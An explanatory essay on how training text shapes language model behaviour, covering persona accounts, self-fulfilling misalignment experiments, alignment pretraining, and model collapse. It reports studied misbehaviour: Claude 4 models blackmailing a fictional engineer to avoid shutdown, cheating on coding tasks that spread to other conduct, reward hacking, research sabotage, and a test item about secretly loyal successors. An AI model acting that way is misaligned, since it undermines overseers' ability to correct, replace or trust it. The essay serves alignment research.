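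A model can also have information about the world that its actions don't reflect. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, on a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and moved into the wall anyway. Across 3,194 decisions, reasoning brought its actions closer to what its estimated beliefs and preferences favoured, although its position on the grid became harder to read from its internal state. The size of this improvement is uncertain, because their model of its preferences predicted only 45% of the actions it took after reasoning in new positions.

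"Predict" therefore has two meanings for a post-trained model. Its next-token probabilities may no longer match how often people write each word, but recent forecasting results show that it can still give good probabilities for events when asked. Such a forecast is the content of the model's answer, and reinforcement learning may improve it.

### A character or a goal of the model's own

Even after reinforcement learning, a model might still be predicting what a certain character would write. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist develops this idea in a 2025 essay, *the void*. When developers first asked base models to write the lines of a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, and the prompts said very little about its personality. The models had to fill in the rest of the character from training text about people and fictional machines. Post-training then rewarded some of the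 character's lines without fully defining the character.

In 2026, Anthropic proposed a more general version, the persona selection model. According to this model, a network learns to write many characters from its original training text, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, people can predict much of the system's behaviour from the Assistant's traits. Anthropic leaves open whether those traits explain all of its behaviour, or whether the network also has aims that don't belong to any character.

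The best evidence for the account concerns what models infer from their own training. Anthropic found that teaching Claude to cheat on programming tasks also made it behave badly in unrelated situations. When the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, the bad behaviour largely stopped spreading. The rewarded code was of the same kind in both cases, but cheating on request is weaker evidence of dishonesty, because it may just be following instructions. This looks like back inference from the rewarded code to a hidden fact, the Assistant's character.

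On the opposing view, training on outcomes can create goals that the network didn't learn from anyone in its training data. Rewarding a network for finishing thousands of long tasks strengthens whatever computations finish them, and a general tendency to pursue some result could help with nearly all of those tasks. Turner argued that such a goal needn't be a desire for reward.

The size of the update affects which view is more plausible. After a small update, nearly everything the model does is something the base model's characters would have done fairly often. After long training with a negligible penalty, it may act in ways that were practically absent from the original text. It is hard to think of a character who would work out 68.4 g of sugar and then answer 0. But this doesn't show that agreement was the model's goal, because it may only have acquired a habit of ending with 0.

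To distinguish a habit of answering 0 from a goal of agreement, researchers could tell the model that 0 is no longer a valid answer and see whether its separate attempts settle on another common answer. A model with only the habit would break the rule or go back to solving the problems, while a model pursuing agreement would look for a new way to agree. Researchers would have to run this test without further training, since the reward could otherwise teach the model a new habit.

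A different experiment could test whether a goal belongs to the Assistant character. Such a goal should disappear when the same network writes the user's side of a conversation or a story about someone else. If the network's writing kept favouring the same outcome whoever was speaking, that would be evidence of a goal outside the character. Researchers would first have to make sure that the network had stopped writing as the Assistant, because the Assistant may still pursue its own aims when it tells a story.

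## When predictions about AI become training data

Reinforcement learning feeds a model's outputs back to it within a single training run. A slower loop, which Kulveit and Hadshar expected to form, runs through the published text that developers use to train later models. A model training on this text still has a target for every token, but the text now comes from a world that includes AI. Earlier models wrote some of it, and some of it consists of people's predictions about systems like the one being trained.

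### Models that behave as the text says they will

Suppose a prompt describes a base model as an AI assistant whose developers plan to replace it. To continue, the model has to draw on training text about machines in that position, and in a lot of science fiction those machines fight back. Stories about treacherous AI could therefore help make a model act treacherously. Turner, posting as TurnTrout, described this worry in 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he considers the effect still "pretty hypothetical".

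The worry fits the persona account of AI assistants. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they replaced documents that discussed AI or hostile non-human minds, which made up 9.3% of the main collection, with other documents. Others got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news reports, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly. In the main versions, the synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text.

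The test was a set of 4,174 questions, each with one good and one bad option. In one question, written by Claude Opus 4.5 from a passage in the scenario *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

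| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, covered questions | Bad choices, held-back questions | Bad choices after post-training, covered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
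| Good examples added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The last column is for models that had the same post-training and a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. "At the end" means a short extra stage after the rest of the base model's training, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

Good examples had a large effect, which extended to questions they didn't cover and persisted after post-training. The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. When they were spread throughout training, they made no difference on the held-back questions, and after post-training the model trained on them did *better* than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct behaviour more easily when the model has already learned about it. Bad examples made a model do worse after post-training only when they were added near the end of base training.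 Models normally see web text throughout training, so the result for bad examples spread throughout training seems closer to the situation that worried Turner.

The comparison between ordinary and filtered text is the most direct evidence about the web as it is, but a preference for one answer position might explain part of the gap in scores. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest such preference, which would pull its score towards 50%.

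The models were also too weak for realistic tests in which an AI uses tools over many steps. Each condition had one training run, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning. The experiment tested only one pass through the loop, since nobody trained another generation of models on published accounts of how these ones behaved.

### Larger models and more realistic tests

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial replication with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and skipped this stage for a third copy. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but gave them no safety training.

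On the original questions, the copies came out in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In chat tests, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In one chat test, about sustained concern for people's well-being, the copy trained on bad documents behaved best. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies were indistinguishable on average.

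This result is some evidence against the idea that a model copies whatever its training text says AIs do, because documents about badly behaved AIs should then make it behave worse. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the topic of alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. The researchers add that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that the models might have behaved well because they recognised the tests.

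Anthropic found stronger effects. In an earlier test, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this happened mostly because post-training had failed to discourage it, rather than because post-training had accidentally rewarded it. Most of the safety training consisted of chats without tools, so in a scenario with tools the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs from the text it was first trained on. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had mainly affected how the model behaved as Claude.

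Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, a statement of the values Anthropic wants it to have, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail, and the improvement in alignment persisted through reinforcement learning. Stories had worked poorly for Tice and colleagues, whose attempts included giving Huckleberry Finn a kind AI companion. Anthropic's stories may have done better because they included the AI's reasons for its choices, but Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories mattered.

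These results show that text about good AIs can improve a model, but not that stories about bad AIs caused the blackmail. Conversations also worked at least as well as documents. Training on three million tokens of chats in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three such tests from 22% to about 1%.

Another experiment from Anthropic suggests that documents can change how a model generalises from later training. Anthropic trained two models on documents about different sets of values, then fine-tuned both on the same preferences about cheese. Each model generalised to the values in its own documents, even on subjects like art and transport. This looks like back inference again, with the documents supplying the likely reasons for the preferences.

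The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has a stake in this question because critics say its scenario could cause the disaster it describes. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group accepts that predictions can be self-fulfilling but thinks this usually requires very prominent text and little subsequent training against the behaviour. It cites an experiment on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. By the group's account, some of the tendency survived training that taught only the format of answers, but it dropped sharply after every kind of training that addressed behaviour.

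That is a fair reading of the evidence on bad examples, but the blackmail case suggests a limit to it. Post-training can override the original text only in the situations it covers, and developers may not know which ones it has missed.

### Retraining on published outputs

The second problem, which researchers call model collapse, can occur whatever the text is about. When models train repeatedly on text from earlier models, their output can drift away from the original human text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites earlier work in which vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning became less varied over successive generations of models.

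When models train on other models' output, rare content disappears first. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain village, and a model learns this frequency exactly. If it writes 1,000 texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the village. In that case, a successor trained only on those texts can't learn from them that the village exists, and later generations trained the same way can't recover that information.

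Common content can drift as well. Retraining the 70/30 model on its own outputs doesn't change A's 70% share on average, but each batch differs from that share slightly by chance, and the next model is trained to match the batch. After enough generations, one token disappears and the model always outputs the other. The remaining token has a 70% chance of being A and a 30% chance of being B.

People may also raise the share of A by publishing text sampled at a low temperature. A temperature of 0.5 turns 70% into 84%, and the next two generations publish text with 97% and 99.9% A. The table shows how the share of A changes under three ways of building the training set, assuming each generation writes 1,000 texts. In the last row, half of each 1,000-text training set is new human text.

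| Training set for each generation | Sampling at the model's own probabilities | Sampling at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last model's text | Ends at always-A or always-B | 99.9% after three generations |
| All earlier text, human and AI, plus the new text | Stays within about 2 points of 70% | Drifts slowly towards 100% |
| Half new human text, half the last model's text | Stays within about 2 points of 70% | Settles at about 83% |

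The 2 points are one standard deviation. Keeping the human text works against random drift because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the training data. It only slows a consistent push, because the human text's share also shrinks.

This may explain some of the disagreement in the research. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes studies in which models trained on all the accumulated text and their error levelled off, but also work arguing that accumulation merely delays collapse, and a result in which collapse persisted even with real data in the mix. There is more agreement about replacing the human text completely. For data that follow a bell curve, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that after $T$ generations the expected distance from the original distribution is at least

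$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{T^2\, d_{\text{eff}}}{128\pi\, n_{\min}}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ measures the complexity of the data and $n_{\min}$ is the smallest number of samples in any generation. Distance here means the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With ten samples for each unit of complexity, the bound is 2.5% after 10 generations, 46% after 50 and 92% after 100. The paper adds that keeping even 1% real data changes the picture qualitatively.

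Models trained this way can predict recent text accurately, but they predict the original human text poorly. A model trained on the text with 97% A can reach a log loss of 0.14 nats on that text, far below the 0.611 that was possible on the original. Its loss on the original text would be 1.05. Its predecessors' outputs have made recent text easier to predict, so anyone who tested the model only on that text would think it had improved.

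A story about a treacherous AI comes true in a different way. If training on it makes later systems more treacherous, the story describes them more accurately, even though word frequencies may hardly have changed. Neither kind of feedback requires a model that chooses its outputs to influence what happens.

### Filtering, adding and labelling text

Removing text about misaligned AI, the most obvious remedy, helped less than adding good examples in experiments by Tice and colleagues. Doing both brought little further benefit over adding good examples alone after post-training. Filters also miss anything that doesn't mention the topic. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that models picked up violent tendencies from other models' output even though the training data contained no references to violence.

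*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* makes a separate argument for filtering technical details. It proposes leaving out documents that would tell a model about its own workings or about the methods people use to detect misaligned systems. The worry is that a model that already has bad aims could use this accurate information. Tice and colleagues also think it could still make sense to filter detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning.

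Favourable examples look more promising, and Tice and colleagues' models lost only two to four percentage points on average across seven tests of ability. But behaviour that is good in one setting can be bad in another. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on examples that were all appropriate in their own setting, then tested them in related settings that called for something different. On questions about gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%. Documents mixed into a huge collection may do less damage than this direct fine-tuning on behaviour, but checking each example separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

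Edward James Young describes a way to keep accounts of misalignment in training data while limiting what a model infers from them. Researchers trained Nemotron 120B on documents explaining that AIs can be misaligned in a special mode, marked by a new token, and are otherwise aligned. They report that misalignment then generalised selectively. The method leaves the information in the model but makes the behaviour conditional, as did the markers for good text in Korbak and colleagues' earlier work.

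Labels on AI-written text address the second problem. They would let developers keep a fixed share of human text, or let a model learn that AI text is a separate source, but they wouldn't help with human-written science fiction. Old text also has no labels, and according to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier studies of collapse offered no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. If half of a collection is AI-written, a detector that removes 90% of the AI text and wrongly removes 5% of the human text still leaves a collection that is about 10% AI-written. *ForTIFAI* (2025) avoids labels by ignoring tokens to which the model already gives high probability, since these are more likely to be machine-written. Its models tolerated over 2.3 times more synthetic data before they collapsed, so the method postpones collapse.

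Hiding discussion of risk from a model also has drawbacks. A model that knew nothing about deception or reward hacking would be poor at helping with safety research or advising on AI policy. It might also discover reward hacking during reinforcement learning and not know enough to recognise it as wrong. In many of Tice and colleagues' good examples, the AI considers the harmful option and explains why it rejects it, which requires some knowledge of the risks.

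Asking people to stop writing about the risks would do more harm than filtering, because human readers would lose the warnings too. Developers can leave text out of a training set while it remains public. The evidence that ordinary warnings cause harm is weak, and good examples helped considerably in some experiments, so adding such examples seems a better first step than suppressing warnings.
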